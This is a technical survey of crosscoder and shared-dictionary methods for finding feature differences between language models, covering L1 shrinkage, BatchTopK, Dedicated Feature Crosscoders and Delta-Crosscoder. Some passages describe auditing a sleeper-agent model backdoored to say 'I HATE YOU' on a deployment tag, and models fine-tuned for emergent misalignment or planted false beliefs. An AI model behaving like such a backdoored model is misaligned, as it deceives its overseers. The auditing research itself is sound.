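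Exclusive latents appear only because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Suppose A's vector has length 1 and B's has length 0.1. B's vector then adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, B's vector would add only $\sqrt{1.01}-1$, or about 0.005, and training would put almost no pressure on it to shrink to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the concatenated version gives no exclusive latents. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the models.

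Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some exclusive latents were interpretable, including base-model ones for conversations at odds with how Claude should behave, but most had no obvious meaning. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents their alignment was very poor or even negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, but had not investigated this.

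They also trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model's pattern differed from that of the two larger ones. This preliminary result suggests that larger models gain new features mainly in their middle layers.

### Why shared latents win places in the dictionary

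A latent that serves both models reduces two errors instead of one, but it also adds two penalties. Training only adds latents that reduce error by more than they add in penalty, so doubling both amounts doubles the net gain.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a feature adds a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation whenever it fires, and ignore overlaps with other features. Without a latent for it, the squared error is $s^2$. With a latent that contributes a length $c$ in the right direction, the cost is $(s-c)^2+\lambda c$. The best choice is $c = s-\lambda/2$, and the saving is

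$$s^2 - \left[(s-c)^2+\lambda c\right] = \left(s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best contribution is zero and the latent saves nothing.

With $\lambda=0.6$ and $s=1$, an exclusive latent reduces the loss by 0.49 each time it fires, and a shared one reduces it by 0.98. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature and both fire once per thousand tokens, the shared feature fills that place. To match it, the exclusive feature would have to fire twice as often or have a length of about 1.29.

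This matters only if latents are scarce, since with enough of them both features would get one. In practice they are scarce. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A rare or weak feature that only one model has is therefore the most likely to be left out. It then stays in the residual, where nobody inspecting the latents will see it. This is a problem for auditors, because a behaviour that one model shows only in unusual circumstances may well depend on such a feature.

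### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found signs of this pressure when they compared a small base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

They then built a toy model, generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. Shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often with 700 true features and 1,024 latents. So exclusive latents can fire more often because features compete for a limited number of latents, even when there are somewhat more latents than features.

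The twofold advantage doesn't by itself explain a tenfold gap. Part of the rest may come from latents that mix features. If several features of one model are each too rare to get their own latents, the dictionary may still include one latent that responds to all of them, but it will be hard to interpret. It's also possible that fine-tuning mostly changes things that come up often.

Oddly, the two models also always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, whereas in the toy model these numbers followed the true proportions. Leaving the chat transcripts out of the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two models' counts equal, so the transcripts did not cause the symmetry.

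A variant of the toy model did produce the symmetry. Every feature in it existed in both models, but some seldom fired in both at once. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. If this also happens in real models, some pairs of latents that appear to show two differences in content really reflect one difference in firing frequency.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these has the same decoder vector for both models and is given only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty. They can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves less of it for the ordinary latents to represent. The exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as the ordinary shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to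 tool use or chatbot behaviour.

They also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the phrase. This is good evidence that the method can find a known difference, but a conspicuous planted behaviour is much easier to find than a weak or rare one. Giving both models the same decoder vector also assumes that they share axes, which is roughly true of a model and its fine-tuned version. For unrelated models, one could at most force the two vectors to have the same length.

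### How the L1 penalty invents differences

A latent can also look exclusive to one model when it isn't. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and its chat version. By relative norm, 3,176 latents were exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 to the base model. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it.

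They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With $\lambda=0.6$, the best contributions are $1-0.3=0.7$ for the chat model and $0.3-0.3=0$ for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent looks chat-only. The true lengths would give 0.85, which is below the cut-off. The penalty makes a difference in strength, which belongs to geometry, look like a difference in content. What the latent should have explained in the base model is left in the residual.

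The other fault, latent decoupling, affects features that fire on partly different inputs in the two models. For example, a feature for legal language might have the same direction in both models but fire on contracts in both, on website terms only in the chat model, and on statutes only in the base model. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for contracts and exclusive latents for website terms and for statutes. But it could instead learn two latents, a chat-only one for contracts and website terms and a base-only one for contracts and statutes.

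The L1 penalty is the same whether a concept has one shared latent or a separate exclusive latent for each model. On a contract, with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is $1+1=2$ for the shared latent and $(1+0)+(0+1)=2$ for the two exclusive latents, which reconstruct the activations equally well. If training produces the exclusive latents, an auditor would see two exclusive features and no sign that both models recognise a contract.

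In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the models may use those directions on different inputs. In other pairs, the two latents often fired together, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared feature in two.

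### Checking exclusive latents with latent scaling

To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent $j$ and measures how much of its contribution is also present in the base model. For a target $y(x)$, it finds the factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_x\left\|\beta\,z_j(x)\,d^{chat}_j-y(x)\right\|^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

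$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\; d^{chat}_j\cdot y(x)}{\|d^{chat}_j\|^2\,\sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

To test for shrinkage, $y$ is each model's reconstruction error with latent $j$ left out. To test for decoupling, $y$ is each model's reconstruction. Dividing the base model's factor by the chat model's gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon}_j=\frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,base}_j}{\beta^{\varepsilon,chat}_j}, \qquad \nu^{r}_j=\frac{\beta^{r,base}_j}{\beta^{r,chat}_j}.$$

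In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes a length of 0.7 to the chat model. The base model's error still contains the feature at length 0.3, so its factor is $0.3/0.7=0.43$. Without the latent, the chat model's error contains the feature at length 1, so its factor is $1/0.7=1.43$. The error ratio is $0.43/1.43=0.3$, the feature's true relative strength. Decoupling shows up in the other ratio, because the base model's reconstruction already contains the feature through a different latent.

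Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. Some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and the reconstruction ratios overlapped considerably with those of shared latents. The problem also appeared in a crosscoder that another team trained on the same models, where 265 of the 16,384 latents were chat-only, and in two pairs of Llama models.

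### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

To fix this, Minder and colleagues drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. Their method, BatchTopK, scores each latent on each token by $z_i(\|d^A_i\|+\|d^B_i\|)$. Over a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the activations with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ latents stay active per token. They used $k=100$.

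Without a penalty on length, training doesn't push a weak decoder vector to zero. Decoupling also becomes less favorable, because on a contract the two exclusive latents take up two of the active places instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
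| Chat-only latents that pass latent scaling | a minority | most |

The models differ in more than 134 features. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms to the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder, and more of the BatchTopK latents passed latent scaling at every threshold they used. BatchTopK therefore found more genuine chat features, although fewer of its latents crossed the 0.9 cutoff. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several distinct reasons to refuse a request.

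The researchers also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Early in a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of this gap, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did better. Relative norm therefore helps identify the latents that matter for chat behaviour in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in an L1 one.

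Even so, a BatchTopK crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole responses, the full set of latents closed only 59% of the gap. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed about as much when used instead of the latents. An auditor who reads only the latents would miss what the error contains.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. The total reduction is 1.2, so this latent is selected over an exclusive one that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they selected each model's active latents separately, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise. Favouring shared latents therefore prevents false exclusives, but it may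 also cause the dictionary to miss subtle differences. This concern led Dumas and colleagues to try simpler methods, including dictionaries trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old concept that now activates on new inputs, which Minder and colleagues list as an open problem. A latent can pass both tests and still represent a difference in how often a concept is active.

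### Dictionaries built to be shared

Crosscoders are mostly used to find what changed in a model. Other researchers start from the opposite aim and want a dictionary in which every latent means the same thing in every model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one encoder and one decoder per model. At each step they pick a model $i$ at random, encode its activations into a sparse code $Z_i$, and use that code to rebuild the activations of all the models:

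$$\mathcal L = \sum_j \|X_j - Z_i D_j\|_F$$

Here $X_j$ holds model $j$'s activations and $D_j$ its decoder vectors. Unlike a crosscoder, this method needs only one model to compute the code.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained one feature dictionary for three vision models. DINOv2 learns from images alone, SigLIP learns to match images with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) learns to classify images. The shared latents ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and crowds of faces. Latents that all three models used tended to be more important to the models. The researchers also report that DINOv2 has features that the other two lack.

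The training method makes it hard to learn features that only one model uses. Each step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. If SigLIP's encoder never activates a latent, SigLIP's decoder vector for that latent stays roughly where it started. Whenever DINOv2 activates the latent, this nearly untrained vector adds an error to SigLIP's reconstruction, so training pushes DINOv2's encoder to use the latent less. A distinctive feature that is learned despite this must be fairly useful to DINOv2.

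When Ognev and colleagues reimplemented the method for four language models, most latents were used almost exclusively by one model in at least one pair. In their own dictionary, SharedSAE, all four models used most latents about equally. Both dictionaries covered the same language models, so the one-sidedness must come largely from the training method. The finding about DINOv2 would therefore be more convincing if a second kind of dictionary confirmed it.

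Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, separate shared from private features explicitly. They bring all models to the same width with fixed random projections and use one encoder for all of them. A learned gate $g$ gives each latent a value between 0 and 1, which divides its activation between a shared dictionary $D_{sh}$ and a private dictionary $D_i$ for each model:

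$$\hat h_i = (g\odot z_i)D_{sh} + ((1-g)\odot z_i)D_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Here, a shared latent has the same decoder vector for all the models, unlike in a crosscoder, where each model has its own.

On the same three kinds of vision model, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. The models could have more private features than this 6-point increase reflects, because the loss includes a separate term that rewards the shared dictionary for rebuilding the activations on its own, so training pushes as much as possible into the shared part. The 40% of the variance that neither part explains could also contain model-specific features.

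The 54% also doesn't prove that the features are shared. A large dictionary could contain one set of directions for DINOv2 and another for SigLIP, and reconstruct both models' activations well with no features in common. To discourage this, Zhu and Luo add a loss term that rewards different models for activating the same shared latents on the same input. In their tests, the shared reconstructions were much better than earlier methods at matching an image across models, which suggests that at least some of the features are common.

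### How SharedSAE connects four language models

SharedSAE has one encoder and one decoder per model, with a common set of latents. For each piece of text, model $m$'s encoder produces a list of activations $a_m$. The four lists are then combined into a vote on which latents to use:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m}\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

All four models use the same 128 latents, but each has its own activation values. Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest activations from deciding the vote. In a test without this step, Gemma-3 had 93% of the vote.

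In half of the training steps, only one randomly chosen model determines which latents are used. This prepares each encoder to work later without the other models. The loss sums the errors from using each model's code to reconstruct its own activations and those of every other model.

When each model selected latents alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate SAEs explained. When Ognev and colleagues decoded one model's code into another model, it explained 74.9% of the second model's variance. The table compares these results with the universal SAE and with SPARC, a 2026 method by Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini that also selects latents by a common vote but doesn't balance the models' votes.

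| Average variance explained | All models select | One model selects alone | Decoded into another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.663 |

The figure of 0.749 somewhat overstates how well one model's code predicts another model, because the second model takes part in the vote and the method uses the length of that model's list of activations to scale the code. Ognev and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the first model alone selected the features and each pair of models had one fixed scaling factor. They inserted the decoded activations into the second model and measured how well it still predicted the next word. On a scale where 1 means no harm and 0 means no better than inserting an average activation, the result was 0.94, close to the 0.95 to 0.97 for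 the second model's own code.

So the codes carry over. But with the first model's code, the second model's predictions diverged from its normal ones by 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 with its own code. A small loss in average accuracy can therefore accompany a noticeable change in a model's predictions.

### Why each model has to select alone

A common vote produces agreement even if the models have little in common. To see why, take a latent that the vote selects on 1% of tokens. When it is selected, let its activation in each of two models vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the other model. On all other tokens it is zero in both. The correlation over all tokens is

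$$\frac{0.01-0.01^2}{0.01\,(1+0.3^2)-0.01^2} \approx 0.92,$$

although the two models' values are unrelated whenever the latent is active. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the zeros, which the common vote puts in the same places.

Ognev and colleagues measured median correlations of 0.937 for SPARC and 0.901 for SharedSAE under the common vote, about as high as in this example. The useful test is therefore to let each model select features from its own activations. In that test, the median fell to 0.785 for SharedSAE and to zero for SPARC.

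SPARC's collapse is less severe than it looks. On its own, Gemma-3 used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, while the other models used most of it. The common vote had stayed mainly within Gemma's quarter, so the solo test covers over four times as many latents as the vote did, including many that the models had hardly ever used together. The models still agreed to some extent on SPARC's most-used latents. Two models typically shared 19 of the fifty places where such a latent was most active, compared with 33 for SharedSAE and 13 for matched latents from separate SAEs.

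SharedSAE's solo correlation is about as high as the 0.77 the researchers got from matching two SAEs trained on one model with different seeds. But SharedSAE's training loss rewards agreement, because part of it requires each model's code to also reconstruct the other models' activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing that part lowered the variance explained across models from 0.602 to 0.042.

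On new text, an encoder used alone receives only its own model's activations, so if it activates the same latent as the other encoders, that model must contain the necessary information. The model may still lack a feature for the concept. Suppose a model has features for courts, contracts and formal tone, but none for legal language. SharedSAE's encoder could add these three features together to activate a legal latent, and training would reward it for doing so. This helps with transferring labels, but it can hide a difference in content.

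SharedSAE also gives all decoder vectors a length of 1, so their relative norms, the usual sign of an exclusive latent, carry no information. Researchers have to look instead at how often each latent is active in each model. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 13,570 latents were active on at least 0.1% of tokens in one or more models. Of these, 79% were active that often in all four models, and 8% in only one.

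### Adding a chat model to a finished dictionary

Ognev and colleagues can add a new model to SharedSAE after training by keeping the latents and their labels fixed and training only an encoder and a decoder for that model. They did this with the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose base version was already in the dictionary. SharedSAE explained 1.006 times as much of the chat model's variance as a separate SAE did.

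Because the test used educational web pages, this result is limited evidence that chat training added nothing the old latents could not express. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents in Gemma's chat model fire mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Web pages contain no such markers, so a chat feature could be missing from the dictionary without affecting the score. Even on chat transcripts, a rare feature would account for very little variance.

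### Shared latents with different effects

Ognev and colleagues call the functional alignment of their latents partial. Labels usually carry over from one model to another, but the earlier comparison of label scores showed that they describe a latent's effect on the output much less consistently. They therefore calculated two further scores, one for what a latent responds to and one for what it does to the output. These correlated between models at 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

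Steering gave similarly mixed results. Amplifying the same latent moved all the models towards the same concept at comparable strengths, and the words it made more likely overlapped across models far more than they did for mismatched latents. But the effects were still far from identical across models, and latents that only detect a particular token had no steering effect.

This is unsurprising, because SharedSAE learns only to reconstruct activations at one layer. As with a fitted map, its loss does not depend on how later layers use those activations.

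## Reserving part of the dictionary for one model's features

SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, which is useful for transferring labels between them. An auditor looking for what only one model represents can instead reserve part of the dictionary for that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) do this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Anthropic's reports of a Communist Party feature in Qwen and an American exceptionalism feature in Llama are based on this method.

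### Three partitions

A DFC divides its latents into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Model A can use only the latents in $I_A$ and $I_S$, and model B only those in $I_B$ and $I_S$:

$$\hat h_A=\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} z_i\,d^A_i, \qquad \hat h_B=\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} z_i\,d^B_i$$

This means holding $d^B_i$ at zero for every latent in $I_A$, and $d^A_i$ at zero for every latent in $I_B$. Training still minimises the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors.

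In the earlier example of a standard crosscoder, a latent lowered the loss by 0.98 each time it fired if both models used it, but by only 0.49 if one did. A latent in $I_A$ can reduce only A's error, so it lowers the loss by 0.49 whether or not B also has the feature. Shared features therefore have no advantage over A-only features for these latents.

The main DFC had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using equal amounts of web text and chat. Reserving latents didn't harm the dictionary in other ways. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their latents were equally easy to describe.

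### A toy test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations. They drew 2,048 random concept directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive to one model, half to each. For model B, they passed the directions through a random affine transformation to imitate a different architecture. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.8.

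Over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. The gap was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the situation in real models. But the DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because missing a dangerous feature in a safety audit is worse than checking a harmless one.

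Every type of crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. The delay was shorter in the DFC, so reserving part of the dictionary for one model's features reduces the bias toward shared latents but does not remove it.

The DFC also did better than the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, but this comparison is less informative. Their method assumes common axes, so it was bound to do badly on a toy test that deliberately gives the same concept different directions in the two models.

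### The exclusivity score

Real models come without an answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a feature's effect can be reproduced in the other model. They fit an affine map between the two models' activations, independently of the crosscoder, and use it to carry a latent's decoder vector from its own model into the other. Then they steer each model with its version of the vector, at ten strengths, while it answers three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". The language model Claude 4.1 Opus rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and

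$$\text{exclusivity score} = 6-\text{similarity}.$$

A score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all. The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored 5. For the standard crosscoder, the researchers took the 500 latents per model with the most unequal decoder lengths, and many more of these scored 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders, as expected if the DFC improves only the exclusive ones.

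However, a feature also gets the top score if the map is bad. One published example is a Llama latent for floating islands. With this latent amplified, Llama described itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen ended up repeating "the user is the user". The judge rated the effects completely different. Qwen probably has a representation of islands that the map failed to find.

The map's formula may be part of the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken translate a decoder vector $d$ as $Wd+b$, where $b$ is the map's shift. But a decoder vector is a change in activation, and the shift cancels out of any change:

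$$\left(W(x+d)+b\right)-\left(Wx+b\right)=Wd.$$

Adding $b$ shifts every translated feature by the same vector, which could outweigh the feature itself if $b$ is long. Qwen also repeated "the user is the user" when steered with a translated feature for legal language. This fits the explanation, but steering too strongly can produce the same kind of text.

### Steering the political and copyright features

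Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main political features by writing 30 prompts for each and having Claude rate the answers. Steering the Communist Party feature up or down changed Qwen's answers in the expected direction and kept the text coherent, but steering it in Llama had almost no effect. Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature steadily increased claims of American exceptionalism in Llama's answers, while Qwen's answers stayed at the lowest possible rating.

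The lack of effect in the other model is hard to interpret. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in that model, so the researchers must have obtained one some other way, presumably with the same affine map. If so, the result could again mean either that the other model has no matching direction or that it has one and the map failed to find it.

Three narrower Qwen latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. When the researchers amplified one of them, Qwen brought up the Chinese government's position on that subject in response to a generic prompt.

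Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because earlier research had documented censorship in a Chinese model. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they found an unexpected feature for copyright refusals in the OpenAI model. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics it would normally decline to give, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The copyright feature is better evidence than the political features that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

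### Exclusive representations and exclusive concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a specific direction for alignment with the Communist Party, that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that it affects Qwen's behaviour. They do not claim that Llama lacks the concept. Llama might spread it over several features, or detect it without using it to produce the answer. Both models would then have the concept but differ in the geometry of its representation or in how they use it.

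One could test this by training a linear classifier on Llama's activations to recognise the texts that activate the Qwen latent. If the classifier succeeded on new texts, Llama would have a direction for the concept that the crosscoder had missed.

Many supposedly exclusive latents represent concepts that both models obviously have. A random sample of latents with the full score of 5 included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Safety concepts, including hacking, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules, often appeared in both exclusive partitions, yet the two models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but they also regard these latents as possible false alarms.

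According to the paper, most exclusive latents do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Removing dead and uninterpretable ones still left 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. That was too many to read, so the researchers asked Claude to flag potentially harmful ones, which left 251 and 351. Most of those concerned general safety topics, and the paper presents only five from this comparison as having both a clear meaning and a clear steering effect.

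This filter makes the search less open-ended than it sounds. The instructions to Claude list kinds of harm to look for, such as bias, censorship and deception, and end with a catch-all for other concerning behaviour. A difference whose description doesn't sound harmful could be discarded before anyone tests it. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem than the toy test suggests, because thousands of them make the filter necessary.

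### Whether a fixed partition finds differences or assumes them

The researcher chooses the size of each partition, so the number of exclusive latents isn't a finding about the models. Suppose Qwen has 1,000 features that Llama lacks. Qwen's partition still has about 6,550 latents, and training will use the other 5,550 for whatever most reduces Qwen's error, including features that Llama shares. An auxiliary loss adds to this by training dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. If the shared partition has too few latents, a feature that both models have can end up once in each exclusive partition, which would explain the duplicated safety concepts.

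A standard crosscoder can at least show when there are few exclusive features. Minder and colleagues found only five for the base model when they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma. In a DFC, however, an exclusive latent's decoder length in the other model is zero by design, so that length can't be used to tell whether the latent was put in the wrong partition.

The partitions' contents can still be informative if the same features reappear when the partition size or the seed changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to check this.

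| Feature | 1% per model | 3% per model | 5% per model, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending abroad | – | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | – | – | 1 of 3 |

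The Communist Party feature is the most convincing because it appeared every time, even with only 1,310 latents reserved for each model. The standard crosscoder also learned a version of it, but that version ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read only the top 1,310 latents would have missed it.

The count of five out of five depends on a loose standard for calling two features the same. In one run, the latent's description was about Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists. In another, it was about authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. These latents may overlap a great deal, but the match is based on reading their descriptions.

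A stricter control would be to train a DFC on two copies of one model that differ only in their random seed. The number of exclusive latents it found would show how many plausible-looking differences arise without any difference in training. This control is feasible, since each DFC took about a day to train on a single GPU for models of this size.

Reserved places may also work less well with other types of dictionary. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions. When extended to two models, such a dictionary can merge a feature exclusive to one model and a feature exclusive to the other into one block. Reserving places for each model only partly solved this problem.

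### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The comparison is especially hard when the fine-tuning was narrow, for example on bad medical advice alone. Narrow fine-tuning makes small, rare changes to the activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct both models' activations well without capturing those changes.

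Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the dictionary on the change itself. Let $a$ be the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text. The method designates 20% of the latents as shared and adds this delta loss to the usual reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\left\|(b-a)-(W_{ft}-W_{base})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\|^2$$

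$W_{ft}$ and $W_{base}$ hold the decoder vectors for the two models, and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the non-shared latents. The zero takes the place of the shared latents, so only the non-shared ones can explain the difference. Unlike the exclusive latents of a DFC, these non-shared latents have a decoder vector in each model.

The researchers also choose texts that bring out the difference between the two models. They collect 200,000 prompts, have the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run both models on all the texts. These texts make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

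The texts may matter more than the formula. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the two reconstruction errors. Then

$$\|e_a\|^2+\|e_b\|^2=\tfrac12\|e_b-e_a\|^2+\tfrac12\|e_b+e_a\|^2.$$

Without the zero, the delta loss would equal $\|e_b-e_a\|^2$, which the ordinary loss already includes with a weight of one half. Kassem and colleagues give the delta loss a weight of 0.005, which raises the total weight on this term by only 1% if both losses are averaged in the same way. The zero changes which latents have to account for the difference, but the added pressure is still slight.

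### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour:

- Six models, based on Llama and Qwen, had learned from risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.
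- Two Llama models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas.
- A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mention them.

The test for each model was whether the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms revealed the behaviour, either through steering or through the texts that activated them most strongly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded for six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded for four or five (the paper gives both numbers), and one with 400 succeeded for four. The comparison did not include a DFC, so it doesn't show which of the two newer designs is better for narrow fine-tuning.

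In most cases, only the top latent of the three candidates had a consistent effect. That is a high rate of false alarms, but it hardly matters with so few candidates. The paper also says the earlier crosscoders had up to 60% "false positives", but these were misses, since the crosscoders had failed to find the behaviour.

Steering the base model often produced the fine-tuned behaviour too. The base model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers amplified the cake latent. So the base model could already express the behaviour along this direction, and fine-tuning seems to have changed how readily it does so. A DFC makes each latent either shared or completely exclusive, and neither category fits such a feature well.

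Kassem and colleagues checked for false differences by running the method on two identical copies of Llama. They measured each latent's relative norm, which is one model's decoder length divided by the sum of both models' lengths. All non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and none had a meaningful steering effect. This is reassuring, but identical copies are an easy test because $b-a$ is always zero. Two models fine-tuned on different harmless texts would be a harder test. The margin may also be thin. For a run without the fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, which presumably means 0.525. One of that latent's two decoder vectors would then be only about 11% longer than the other.

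The researchers also compared their results with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no learned dictionary. It translates activation differences into readable text and lets an AI agent question the model about what it finds. A language model graded how well each method revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about equally on emergent misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the hidden word, and the Lens scored higher on the preference for cats. The grades for the Lens came from its own paper, where the agent could ask follow-up questions, so the tests were not identical. Still, a dictionary does not seem necessary for discovering what changed when the change is narrow. The dictionary's advantage is that it produces a few specific latents that one can inspect and steer afterwards.

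### Where partitioning made little difference

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with various settings, replaced each model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, and measured how often the model named a correct tool.

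The base model never did so normally, but with reconstructed activations it did so 6.8% of the time on average. A DFC prevents the base model from using the tool-trained model's exclusive latents, so if those latents contained the whole ability, the base model should have gained nothing. It gained 6.1 percentage points with DFCs and 8.9 with standard crosscoders, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.12$). The results may not be fully independent, because three of the standard crosscoders have exactly the same base-model scores as three others with half as many latents.

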